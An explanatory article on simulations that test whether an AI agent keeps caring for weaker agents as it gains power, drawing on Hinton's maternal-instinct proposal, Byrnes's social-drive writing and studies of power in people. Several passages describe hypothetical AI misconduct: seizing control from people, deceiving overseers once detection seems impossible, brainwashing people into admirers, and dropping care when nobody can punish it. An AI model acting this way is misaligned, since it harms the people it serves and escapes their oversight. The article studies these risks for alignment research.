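# Simulations that test whether artificial agents keep caring for the weak as they grow stronger

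## What these environments are and why they are proposed

Some researchers build simulated worlds in which one artificial agent becomes much stronger than the others, and record whether it still looks after the weak. An agent is a program that observes the simulated world, acts in it and usually learns from the results. Researchers use these simulations to study an AI safety proposal that programmers should give advanced AI something like human sympathy, so that it treats people well even when nothing forces it to. Tests of such drives usually put agents of similar strength together. Others often repay kindness and punish cruelty in those settings, so good behaviour there is only weak evidence of how an agent would act if others did neither.

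An environment of this kind might place two agents on a grid where food appears at random. On any day one finds a meal and the other finds nothing, and over many days both learn to split what they find. The designer then makes one agent ten times as productive and leaves the other unable to gather food, so it will starve unless its partner feeds it. The strong agent can keep sharing, though it now gets nothing in return, or it can stop, or give just enough to keep the other alive. The simulation tests which of these it does.

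The answer matters because the people who build AI are, for now, mostly stronger than it, since they train it, correct it and can switch it off. If AI outgrows its makers, they will be closer to the position of the agent that cannot feed itself, and they will depend on dispositions that AI formed while they were stronger. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks today's systems have the wrong dispositions. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he told *The Atlantic*, in an interview that Ma (2026) summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that nobody meant that, but it might still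 take control away from people much of the time, because that is how to get things done.

### Rewards, habits and drives

Most of these simulations use reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a piece of code called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, the reward. The agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) starts out close to random, and the learning algorithm shifts it towards actions that have led to higher total reward. This total is usually a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The agent's behaviour comes from the reward function and the world in which it learns, since the programmer doesn't tell it which actions to take.

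Sharing can arise here in two different ways, which made-up numbers for the two agents on the grid can illustrate. An agent's own reward is the reward it gets from its own tasks, apart from anything that happens to others. Suppose that giving away half a meal reduces the finder's own reward by 1 point, and that half a meal is worth 3 points to an agent with an empty stomach. Suppose also that each agent permanently stops sharing with a partner that has refused once. Refusing today saves 1 point, but from tomorrow it loses the agent an average of 1 point a day, because the agent would have received 3 points on half the days and given up 1 on the other half. The discounted value of that loss is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the point saved whenever γ is above one half. So an agent that looks far enough ahead does best to share even if it has no concern for its partner. This is reciprocity, which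 means helping because the other party can later return the help or withhold it.

After the shift, the strong agent finds food every day and never needs its partner's half, so it loses nothing by refusing to share at any value of γ. It learned to share under payoffs that favored sharing, but the new payoffs favor refusing. The habit may persist for a while, because a learned policy tends to carry over to situations that resemble the old ones, and the algorithm may need a long run of unreturned gifts before the policy changes. A researcher who watches only the first hundred steps could mistake a fading habit for concern, and one who turns learning off at the moment of the shift might never see it fade.

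The other way is to add a social drive to the reward function, meaning a term that responds to other agents' states or opinions. In the simplest version, the agent's total reward is its own reward plus w times its partner's welfare, where w is a weight set by the programmer. Giving away half a meal then changes the total by 3w − 1 points, which is a gain whenever w is above one third. This calculation doesn't include repayment, so the result is the same if the partner stops repaying. An agent that gives on these terms shows care as this reference defines it, because it acts for another's welfare at a net loss to its own reward, without counting on getting anything back.

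Even so, other incentives can outweigh a drive to help that remains unchanged in the code. If helping takes time, and the strong agent now produces ten times as much in that time, it gives up 10 points by helping instead of 1, and w has to exceed 3⅓ before it helps. If helping only takes food from a large surplus, the agent may give up almost nothing. The designer therefore has to decide whether becoming ten times as productive makes caring harder or easier.

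It is also hard to tell a drive from a habit in people, because nobody can read their reward function. Steven Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) argues that the wish to be liked and admired is innate, not a strategy people learn because it benefits them. Byrnes, who researches how to give future AI good motives, notes that small children crave admiration even where it gains them nothing. He would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for him. The wish also varies a great deal from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, and seems to be nearly absent in some psychopaths. This evidence is mostly everyday observation, and a determined sceptic could explain some of it as habit carried over from cases where admiration did bring benefits. But looking for the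 behaviour where it brings no benefit is a sound method, and a simulated shift in power removes the benefit on purpose.

### Drives modelled on human ones

Byrnes's broader subject is "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would work on the same principles as the human brain. He expects it to be a kind of reinforcement learner, with a learned model that predicts what will happen, a part that proposes actions, and a part that estimates how well they will turn out. Programmers could write any reward function they liked into its source code. Byrnes thinks people have a reward function too, made up of innate drives such as the reward for eating when hungry, and that compassion, norm-following and much else grow out of it.

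Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines that a group has already built a powerful AI that pursues its reward with callous indifference to human welfare. The programmers ask what reward function they should use instead. Byrnes looks to human drives for ideas because, if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too.

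Two of those drives matter most here. **Sympathy Reward** is positive reward for thinking that someone else, generally a friend, feels pleasure, and negative reward for thinking that they feel displeasure. **Approval Reward** uses the same mechanism when the other person is thinking about you, so it is rewarding to believe that they think well of you. Byrnes argues that in people, Approval Reward develops into a wish to impress friends and get credit for helping them, and into pride and a self-image that make people follow social norms. Both drives have a reversed form for enemies, which produces pleasure in their suffering and an urge to pick fights. Byrnes would leave the reversed forms out of a machine.

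A powerful system that cares only about how people feel might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes counts on Approval Reward to counter this through respect for what people themselves prefer. The danger is hard to see while an agent is weak, because a weak agent cannot strap anyone to a table. An experiment among equals could therefore make sympathy alone look safer than it would be in a powerful agent.

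Both definitions depend on what the agent *thinks* about the other, so an agent whose reward drops when it notices suffering can either relieve the suffering or stop noticing it. Byrnes points out that people who suffer along with another may help or may shut the other out, as happens in compassion fatigue. A simulation can prevent the second response by tying the drive directly to the partner's energy level, which the program knows exactly. This is much easier to build, and it makes the drive more robust than it would be in a system that has to infer other people's feelings from what it sees and hears and somehow link its reward function to concepts it has learned for itself.

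Byrnes warns against simply copying human drives. These drives have always operated in a human body and culture and at human speed, so they may not produce the same behaviour elsewhere. Human niceness has also developed among people of roughly comparable power, and Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether the part that comes from Approval Reward depends on some chance of getting caught.

### Three ways to shift the balance

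An agent can outgrow a caregiver, gain resources or take charge of dependents. The three settings resemble each other, but they test different things.

An agent that outgrows its caregiver starts out as the weaker of the two. The caregiver raises, feeds, teaches or protects it until it can do more than the caregiver can. The power gap, meaning how much more one agent can do, own, know or enforce than another, closes and then reopens in the other direction. This setting is the closest to the relation between AI and its makers, but its results are hard to interpret. A caregiver that controls food and correction can produce obedience that looks just like care while that control lasts. Once the agent has grown, the caregiver's usefulness to it is mostly over, and a plain reward maximiser gains nothing by repaying past help.

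The strong agent on the grid got ahead by gaining resources. In this setting, the partners and their shared history stay the same while one of them comes to have more food, better tools or greater skill. The designer can change the payoffs and leave everything else alone, which makes this the best setting for separating habit from drive. The poorer agent may still have something to trade or some means of retaliation, and the designer can remove these gradually to see where sharing stops.

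An agent that takes charge of dependents becomes responsible for others who cannot stay alive or well without it. If it has never dealt with them as equals or received anything from them, a habit of exchange with them cannot explain its help. It also controls much of how they live, so it can keep them all alive and still treat them badly.

If an AI outgrew its makers, all three changes could well happen at once. The agents on the grid already combine two, because one grows rich while the other becomes dependent. Researchers still have good reason to test the changes separately, because if care collapses in a combined run, the result does not show which change caused it.

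### Hinton's mother and child

Hinton's proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" is the best-known version of the idea that a stronger AI should care for weaker people. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, traces the proposal to a keynote at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. According to a commentary on illuminem, Hinton reasoned that people will not be able to keep machines submissive once the machines are smarter, and that the only workable model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asked whether the maternal instinct exists. The answer matters much more to someone who hopes to copy the human mechanism than to a programmer who only needs a reward term that works.

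The comparison to a mother and baby is also imperfect because babies grow up, so the mother's sacrifice ends and she sometimes gets something in return. People who depended on a far more capable AI might stay dependent permanently. A simulation in which the dependents recover after a while would therefore test a milder case than the one Hinton has in mind.

Balogh quotes Hinton as answering "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun. Hinton added that AI would have to care about people more than it cares about itself. Almost a year later, *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026) reported Hinton's view that almost nobody was working on the problem. That is a fair impression of how small the effort is, although Byrnes had by then spent years on human social drives.

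At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton also raised a doubt about the proposal itself. He questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last in a system able to change its own code, according to the account of EFE's reporting in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The story by EFE, a Spanish news agency, appeared in ABC Color as *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). It opened with a choice between AI as a tiger cub that grows up and devours the family and AI as a mother with a program to look after a helpless baby.

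This is in tension with a more hopeful claim that Balogh attributes to Hinton, that a caring system could switch off its own care but would not want to. There is a good argument for this claim: an agent that cares about its dependents can foresee that they would fare worse if it stopped caring, so it has a reason to keep its care. But it could also lose that care unintentionally, for instance as a side effect of a rewrite meant to make it faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot show whether an agent would keep its care, because it changes the agent's policy but not the reward function the programmer wrote.

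No published experiment found so far tests the whole proposal. A full test would give agents a social drive, let them learn among equals or under a caregiver, and then make one of them far stronger while learning continued. It would count how often the strong agent still helped when helping required a sacrifice and could not be repaid. The existing evidence comes from experiments that test parts of this. In Balogh's experiment, one neural network (the "mother") raises another (the "child") to care for third parties. The experiment tests whether the child still cares for them as it keeps learning and its own reward grows, but it does not measure whether the child has become more capable than the mother.

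## Why kindness among equals might or might not survive a shift in power

An agent may share food with an equal because the equal will repay it, because somebody would punish it for refusing, because the other's hunger lowers its own total reward, or because it takes pride in being generous. All four motives can produce the same behaviour between equals, but they lead to different behaviour once one agent becomes much stronger. A designer can use a simulation to tell them apart only by knowing what behaviour to predict from each. An agent may have several of these motives, and habit can keep it helping for a while after its reason for helping has gone, so the predictions are for how it behaves once it has had time to learn and its behaviour has settled.

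### Help that depends on repayment

Suppose two agents meet every day, and each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, both measured in points of own reward. If both always help, each gains b − c a day. Suppose also that each stops helping forever once the other has refused. An agent that refuses today still receives b today, because its partner hasn't seen the refusal yet, and gets nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ, continuing to help is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total and refusing is worth b. The agent does best to keep helping if

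(b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b, which simplifies to γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, γ has to be at least one third. The agents on the grid needed a γ of at least one half because only one of them could help each day. Permanent refusal is the worst a partner can do by withholding help, so if that threat doesn't keep the exchange going, milder ones won't either.

After a shift in power, the two agents gain and lose different amounts by helping each other, and the strong agent's choice depends only on its own gains and losses. It keeps helping while γb ≥ c, where c is what it gives up by helping and b is what the weak agent's help is worth to it. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exchange ends once the weak agent's help is worth less than about 1.11 points, which doesn't take a large power gap. If the weak agent's help was worth 3 points at first and loses value in proportion as the strong agent grows, the exchange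 ends when the strong agent is 2.7 times as strong. If the strong agent's time also becomes more valuable at the same rate, so that it gives up more by helping, the exchange ends when it is about 1.6 times as strong. The weak agent's need doesn't appear in the condition, so the strong agent would stop helping at the same point even if the weak agent were starving.

The threshold of 1.11 applies when the agents trade help one for one, but a weak agent can accept less help than it gives. Suppose its help is worth 1 point a day to the strong agent, which helps only every second day. Refusing to help would save the strong agent 1 point but forfeit about 4.7 points of discounted future gains, so it keeps helping. Reciprocity can therefore produce a gradual decline in help, and a researcher might mistake the remaining help for care. Help has to stop completely only when the weak agent has nothing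 left to offer.

Other agents can also affect whether an agent benefits from behaving well. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that competed for a resource. Each agent could visit another, and both chose whether to fight or give way. Agents benefited from following a convention, such as letting the visitor have the resource, because it prevented fights. The researchers then ranked the agents and gave the higher-ranked one a payoff f, between 0 and 1, whenever both fought. An agent that gave way to an aggressor got 0.4 points. When f was below 0.4, even the top-ranked agent followed the convention, because it gained less from winning a fight than from giving way. Above 0.4, the top-ranked agents began to fight everybody. When 20 agents met at random, the convention collapsed entirely at an f of about 0.7, after which the top half always fought and the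 bottom half always gave way.

The outcome was much better when agents could learn whom to visit. Other agents avoided the bullies, most of the population kept the convention at every value of f, and at most about a fifth of the agents always fought. In a third version, an agent's rank depended on its past payoffs. Successful cooperators attracted visitors and rose in rank, then became aggressive, lost their visitors and sank again.

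The agents in Foley and colleagues' study learned by simple reinforcement learning and had no social drives, so the results show how far self-interest alone can restrain a strong agent. It restrained them up to a sharp threshold in power. Beyond it, the weak did well because they could go elsewhere. Dependents can't leave, and a strong agent that gains nothing from them wouldn't lose anything if they avoided it.

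### Good conduct that depends on getting caught

Fear of punishment deters misconduct under a different condition. If misconduct brings a gain G, others detect it with probability p and the penalty is L, then the agent has no incentive to misbehave while p × L ≥ G. With a gain of 2 points and a penalty of 20, a 10% chance of detection is enough. A stronger agent may have more to gain and be harder to punish. If the gain doubles and the penalty halves, the chance of detection has to reach 40%, even though the agent may now be better at hiding what it does.

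The punisher and the agent that needs help can be different agents. A guard could force a strong agent to feed a dependent that has no power at all, and the arrangement would last until the strong agent became more powerful than the guard. So the arrangement depends on the power gap between the strong agent and whoever enforces the rules. If people came to depend on an AI that behaved well only out of fear, they would be both the dependents and the guards, and they would grow weaker in both roles.

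The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An agent that overestimates the risk will keep behaving well after enforcement has ended, while one that experiments will eventually learn that misbehavior is no longer punished. An agent that behaves well out of fear can also have a spotless record until it sees a safe opportunity to misbehave.

### Sympathy for the other's state

An agent with a sympathy term in its reward function helps while w × v ≥ c, where w is the weight on the dependent's welfare, v is how much the help benefits the dependent, and c is again what the helper gives up by helping. As on the grid, the condition doesn't include anything the agent gets in return. If the dependent gets hungrier, v goes up and the agent has more reason to help, whereas an agent that helps only to get something in return would not respond. A designer who widens the power gap has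 to keep track of c, because an increase in c could look like a loss of sympathy.

Human sympathy is less steady than this formula implies. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a person's bodily arousal on seeing someone multiplies the sympathy they feel, and that this arousal roughly tracks how important the other person seems to them. If m is the multiplier, the condition for helping becomes m × w × v ≥ c. With w = 0.5, v = 3 and c = 1, help ends when m falls below two thirds. People who have lost all their power might well come to seem less important, and then sympathy for them would shrink as the gap widened, even if nobody was thinking about repayment. Programmers can leave this feature out of artificial agents, but researchers who included it could easily mistake the decline for reciprocity.

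Byrnes lists other ways for sympathy to fail. People may ignore the sufferer, see them as an enemy or a kind of automaton, or believe they are fine. All of these spare people the discomfort of sympathy, so Byrnes wonders why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, since others would admire it. If so, human sympathy depends partly on approval, and a machine with sympathy but no desire for approval might turn away from suffering more often than people do.

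It also matters whether sympathy works at a distance. Byrnes argues that if the brain's reward function penalised only the sight of a big spider, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would learn to do that. He thinks real brains avoid this problem because the penalty also applies to merely believing that a spider is near. A simulated agent needs something equivalent if its dependents can move out of view, since otherwise walking away brings it the same relief as helping.

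The danger of forced bliss also has milder forms. Byrnes says that sympathy somewhat inclines people to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes, and that people who pay little attention to others may want for them whatever they would like themselves.

### Pride and the imagined admirer

Byrnes sets out the case for pride in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He imagines a man, Alex, who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh judging it now and being appalled. So the plan feels bad to Alex, and he probably drops it, even if it was certain to work and the real Hugh would have been pleased with the result.

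If pride works like this, an agent keeps helping while P ≥ c, where P is the reward it gets from living up to its own self-image. This condition doesn't depend on repayment or detection, so Alex's growing ability to fool Hugh makes no difference. It also doesn't depend on the dependent's welfare, so a proud provider could keep delivering food to a dependent that needed rest instead.

Byrnes thinks some people act on such a self-image even when they are confident nobody will find out, and sometimes even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. One commenter objected that people who work on philosophy and long-term strategy seem mostly to want the approval of other living people. Byrnes replied that if a few people sometimes act from pride, then brains can produce that motive, and he can study how. This is a fair answer for someone looking for a mechanism to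 copy, but it gives no reason to expect the motive to appear in an agent unless somebody carefully builds it in.

The same commenter also pointed out that if imagined approval drifts from what is good, no feedback will correct it. Another asked what would happen if an AI came to want approval from other AIs instead of from people. In a simulation with several strong agents, each might take pride in whatever the others admired, which might not include looking after the weak.

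### Byrnes's pessimist and optimist

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes a dialogue about whether pride depends on real approval, with an imaginary figure on each of Byrnes's shoulders arguing one side.

The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly try to maximise their future prestige and deceive themselves about this when it helps. He thinks the motive is real and sometimes very important, though it doesn't explain everything. A superintelligent AI that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human can now. His other example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A far more powerful mind could devise lies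 whose discovery was inconceivable, and nothing would then hold it back. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward, the drive to be well thought of, produces some cooperation among people of comparable power because they can catch and shame one another, but that it won't make a superintelligence nice to humans.

The optimist accepts that Approval Reward produces desires of this kind, but says that it also produces pride in one's virtues, which isn't a plan for getting future approval. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but they don't try to brainwash the character into liking them, since it doesn't exist. The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, and the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

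The pessimist then concedes that pride may work for a while, but says that in the long run it needs actual experiences of winning approval and getting caught. He argues that people go badly wrong when they are cut off from others, and also when they have unchecked power over them. The optimist responds with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 30 years with great though not absolute power and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need real approval occasionally, researchers could find out why. The cause might be some adjustable setting in the brain, and a machine could have a different one.

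The pessimist doubts that kindness would survive, because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose labels for honest and dishonest behaviour shape what feels good or bad to a machine. If the labelling continues, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them, and the machine will learn the wrong lesson. If the labelling stops, the machine's feelings will gradually lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world changes. The optimist agrees to set this problem aside.

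He goes back to the honesty example instead. Byrnes notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even when he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him, as long as he is confident that he is right. So fear of disapproval can't be the main motive. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and hates to fail by that standard, especially in public but also in private. The optimist adds that an aversion to risk shouldn't be mistaken for niceness, because a ruthless AI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

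Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that they are "not automatic" and arise only in a certain kind of setup.

The optimist's observation about honesty is good evidence against the simplest version of the pessimist's view. But it comes from a man who has always lived among people who could catch him, so it can't show how long his pride would last without them. The updating dilemma is a more serious problem. Byrnes leans towards continued updating if he has to choose, partly because people already live that way. A powerful AI would then keep learning from human approval when it could easily manipulate the people giving that approval.

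The two figures do make different predictions about how long the agent will keep helping. Suppose that the agent gains 2 points from pride in helping and loses 1 point by helping, and that its pride fades by 5% for each month without real approval. It will help for 13 months and stop in the 14th, whether it is twice or a thousand times as strong as its dependent. If the optimist is right and pride lasts without real approval, the agent will never stop. An experiment that ended after six months couldn't distinguish between these predictions.

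### The setup that might make pride robust

Byrnes describes two routes to taking pride in something, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think highly of wine expertise, so he takes it up and feels proud of it. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine first, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feels proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

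Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for machines. If an AI learns from Hugh's approval, every success involves Hugh expressing approval, but only some involve real honesty, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Equals can often see through a pretence, so the difference may not show until the AI is strong enough to deceive Hugh reliably. Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, in which an innate dislike of confusion might grow into a stable pride in honesty and clear explanation. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way.

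Byrnes also applies this route to compassion. Everyone learns from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, and so comes to take pride in being compassionate. If he is right, an agent that has never needed compassion may have no basis for such pride, and it would matter whether the strong agent in a simulation had once been weak. Byrnes has not tested any of this. His pessimist character finds it terrifying to rely on such a convoluted mechanism when power is more unequal than ever, while his optimist hopes the mechanism is a special case of something simpler.

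*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests a less demanding standard, under which an AI's virtues needn't resemble human ones as long as together they make it behave safely every time it actually has a chance to go rogue. By that standard, a simulation designer needs to give a strong agent the opportunities for neglect it would really have, and see what it does. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its virtues don't forbid.

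### An earlier exchange about power

The worry about equal power is older than Byrnes's dialogue. Cameron Berg's *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022) proposed that researchers work out how the human brain produces moral and helpful behaviour, then build a refined version into AI. Berg expected this behaviour to survive an increase in intelligence. Young children and chimpanzees help others who are struggling, and so do most extremely intelligent people. Berg wrote that intelligence and helpfulness have no meaningful correlation among humans, though a few studies find a weak positive one.

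A commenter asked whether human values are the way they are, and stay stable over a lifetime, only because people live among many others of roughly equal power. Berg had not thought much about this, and compared it to a repeated game in which trusting others is a bad idea because they exploit "suckers". That comparison covers the danger to a kind agent among ruthless ones, but not the case the question was really about, a strong agent that nobody can exploit.

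Another reply took the saying that power corrupts as a sign that human social instincts alone are not stable as capability grows, and suggested using a simulation to find their limits. One sceptic thought that good behaviour is the best strategy for people because they keep one another in check. The sceptic added that human differences in intelligence are too small to show what a much larger gap would do. Someone in the thread also partly backed away from the view that good behaviour depends only on such checks, noting that benevolent rulers have existed, although not reliably.

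The most specific objection was that human kindness isn't robust to "relative scale", meaning that it needs roughly equal power and otherwise fails quickly, as in people's treatment of animals that aren't pets. The remedy proposed in the thread was to train agents with very different amounts of computing power, see how stable their social behaviour is, and work out how to tune their instincts to keep it stable.

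Berg's evidence doesn't answer this objection, because it is about intelligence rather than power. Very clever people still live among others who can refuse to cooperate with them, report their crimes or take them to court. The next section covers more relevant evidence, about people who gain power over others.

### Maternal care as the model

Kindness between equals may be self-interested, so a researcher could instead start with a relationship that is already unequal. The pseudonymous writer Catnee argues for this in *Recreating the caring drive*, using maternal care as the model. Certain cues around birth redirect a powerful mother's efforts towards a helpless baby. Catnee prefers this model to cooperation because even a completely selfish agent would cooperate in a repeated game of unknown length, while a mother's care looks much less selfish. People also shouldn't expect to be of any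 use to a superhuman AI.

Catnee suggests first rewarding an agent for its own survival, then introducing a "baby" and basing the agent's whole reward on how long the baby survives. This could show how skilfully an agent learns to look after another, but not whether it would make a sacrifice, because by then it has no reward of its own to give up. To test for care, a designer would have to leave the agent some goals of its own.

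One commenter doubted that parenting is as unselfish as it looks. In some cultures a child's success raises the whole family's standing and the child's debts fall on everyone, and parents may expect support in old age. Catnee had counted care for children up to about 25, and the commenter noted that a 24-year-old and a parent can cooperate for tactical reasons. Researchers therefore need further tests to find out if the behaviour is altruistic, whether the model is friendship or parenthood. The commenter suggested changing the balance of power in the simulation to see whether the agents start to betray one another.

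The commenter also thought that the innate part of infant care may be fairly simple: people dislike hearing a baby cry and like seeing a happy one, and culture supplies much of the rest. A machine that only wanted babies to smile could do terrible things with enough power. Catnee replied that parents accept some crying now so that the child will be happy later, and that most bad parenting comes from a lack of ability rather than of good intentions.

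Another objection was that a drive to care can settle on the wrong target. People satisfy the wish to care for something small with pets, which cost less than children and stay childlike for longer. Better technology could produce still more appealing substitutes, and an AI might come to prefer its own substitutes to people. Catnee answered that it is very hard to persuade a mother to swap her baby for something cuter. The critic agreed that the bond is hard to break, but noted that people also become deeply attached to pets and still neuter them. A caregiver's affection may therefore not give a dependent any say in what happens to it.

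Animals also abandon offspring when they could do better by starting again. Catnee predicts that training will never produce this behavior in an agent that can have only one baby in its lifetime, which is easy to test. If the prediction holds, the strong agent's care may depend on whether it can replace its dependents, and an AI that could create new beings to look after would be a less reliable caregiver than a mother with an only child. Catnee also expects babies to feel little care for their mothers, because there was little selection pressure for it. If so, people have less reason to hope that an AI will look after them because they raised it.

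The objection that kindness depends on repayment doesn't apply to maternal care, at least while the child is small. Maternal care is a form of sympathy directed at particular dependents, so it doesn't need a separate prediction. Leaving out habit and mixed motives, the four explanations predict the following.

| Explanation | Good treatment continues while | As the power gap widens | Telltale pattern |
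|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | γ × b ≥ c, where b is the value of the weak agent's help to the strong one | Help declines, and ends when the weak agent has nothing to offer | Help follows what the dependent can return and ignores its need |
| Fear of getting caught | p × L ≥ G | Good conduct lasts until enforcement is too weak, then may end suddenly | The agent behaves worse when it believes that nobody can detect or punish it |
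| Sympathy | w × v ≥ c, where v is the benefit to the dependent | No change, unless the price of care rises or the dependent comes to seem less important | Help rises with need, even without repayment or observers |
| Pride | P ≥ c | No change if imagined approval is enough; otherwise a slow decline | Any decline follows the time since the agent last received real approval |

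## How people and animals treat the weak when they gain power

A designer who copies human sympathy into a machine needs to know what happens to sympathy when people gain power. Powerful people can act callously for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Power may weaken their feelings for others. It may let them gain more by behaving badly, at less risk, without changing their feelings. Or callous people may be more likely to seek power, in which case power didn't make them callous. These possibilities call for different experiments, and psychologists have run some of them.

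### What powerful people feel

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, gave 118 students a questionnaire about how much power they generally had in their relationships, such as whether they could get others to do what they wanted. They then paired the students with strangers of the same sex. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about an event that had caused them great emotional pain.

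Listeners with little sense of power felt more distress when the speaker was more distressed (standardised slope 0.36, where 0 means no relation), and also more compassion (0.31). Among listeners with a strong sense of power, neither slope differed reliably from zero. The interaction between the listener's power and the speaker's distress was −0.20 for the listener's distress and −0.25 for the listener's compassion. Both interactions are modest, and the one for distress was only just statistically significant.

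The powerful listeners judged the speaker's distress about as accurately as the other listeners did, and they heard stories that independent raters considered more intense. But they were less interested in getting to know their partner. Van Kleef and colleagues think this explains the result, because people who depend less on others have less reason to invest in them. This explanation is close to Byrnes's idea that sympathy for someone grows or shrinks with how important they seem. An agent that worked the same way could detect a dependent's hunger perfectly and still respond weakly.

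The study is limited because the students had no power over each other and the researchers measured feelings rather than help. They also measured power instead of assigning it, so something else that goes with feeling powerful, such as already having enough friends, could explain the result.

A related claim, that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view, has not replicated well. Galinsky and colleagues (2006) originally found a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Ebersole (2016) reported a replication with 2,969 participants, in which the difference was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, reported mixed results across several samples and an overall estimate compatible with no effect. These results are consistent with the study by van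 Kleef and colleagues, in which powerful listeners also read other people well enough.

The kind of power someone has may matter. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* compared influence over others with freedom from others' influence in 295 people. Those with influence over others stereotyped less than those who were free from others' influence. But neither group differed significantly from a control group, and the effects were much smaller than in the original experiment. An AI that outgrew its makers would gain both kinds of power, so a designer can't assume they have the same effect.

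### What people do when they can take from others

In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly appointed 162 Swiss students as leaders with power over other people's money. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points, worth real money, and the follower received 190. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. Everyone was anonymous, and followers had no say.

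With one follower and no extra option, a leader had an estimated 39% chance of taking from the follower. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option, and 78% with both.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked students what a responsible leader should do, before anybody knew who would lead. Only about 3% chose taking from the follower. The researchers announced this result, appointed leaders, and gave a random group more followers and later the extra option. Among leaders who had originally rejected taking, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took from followers in the later rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less at the start, but gaining power affected them just as much. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

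Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power makes people feel less discomfort at breaking a norm. But power also changed what the leaders could gain. Each way of taking removed 6 points from the followers for every 5 the leader gained. Suppose a leader adds the followers' total welfare, multiplied by a weight w, to their own payoff. With one follower, that leader would take only if w was below 3/4, because giving is better above that. The extra option raises this limit to 4/5. Having three followers instead of one lowers it to 1/2, because giving then brings each of them 20 points. So a fixed weight on total welfare can't explain why leaders with more followers took more often. With one follower, it could explain the effect of the extra option only if many leaders' weights fell between 3/4 and 4/5.

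The explanation might be a fixed reluctance to behave badly. A leader who needs 100 points to overcome it will refuse 50 and accept 150 with the same reluctance. Leaders may also consider how much each person loses, which fell from 60 points to 20 when three followers shared the loss. In both cases, the leader's character stays the same. A researcher who ran the same test on artificial agents could easily report that power had corrupted them when only the payoffs had changed.

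Nobody could identify these leaders, so they had no reputation to protect, and reputation seems to matter a great deal. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom researchers had made to feel temporarily powerful or powerless. On average, power had no significant effect on how much people helped, gave or cooperated. Power increased this behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see it and reduced it by 0.37 when they could not, though the confidence interval for the second figure just includes zero. Powerful people were also more responsive to appeals that stressed what the giver would gain, but not to those that stressed the benefit to others.

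This is roughly the pattern to expect if powerful people are generous partly for the sake of their reputation. But the figure for visible behaviour is unreliable. It is based on ten effects, four of which form two pairs. Each pair has one published and one unpublished effect, with the same sample size and proportion of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted two experiments twice. Some of the confidence intervals they list also have the opposite sign to the effect.

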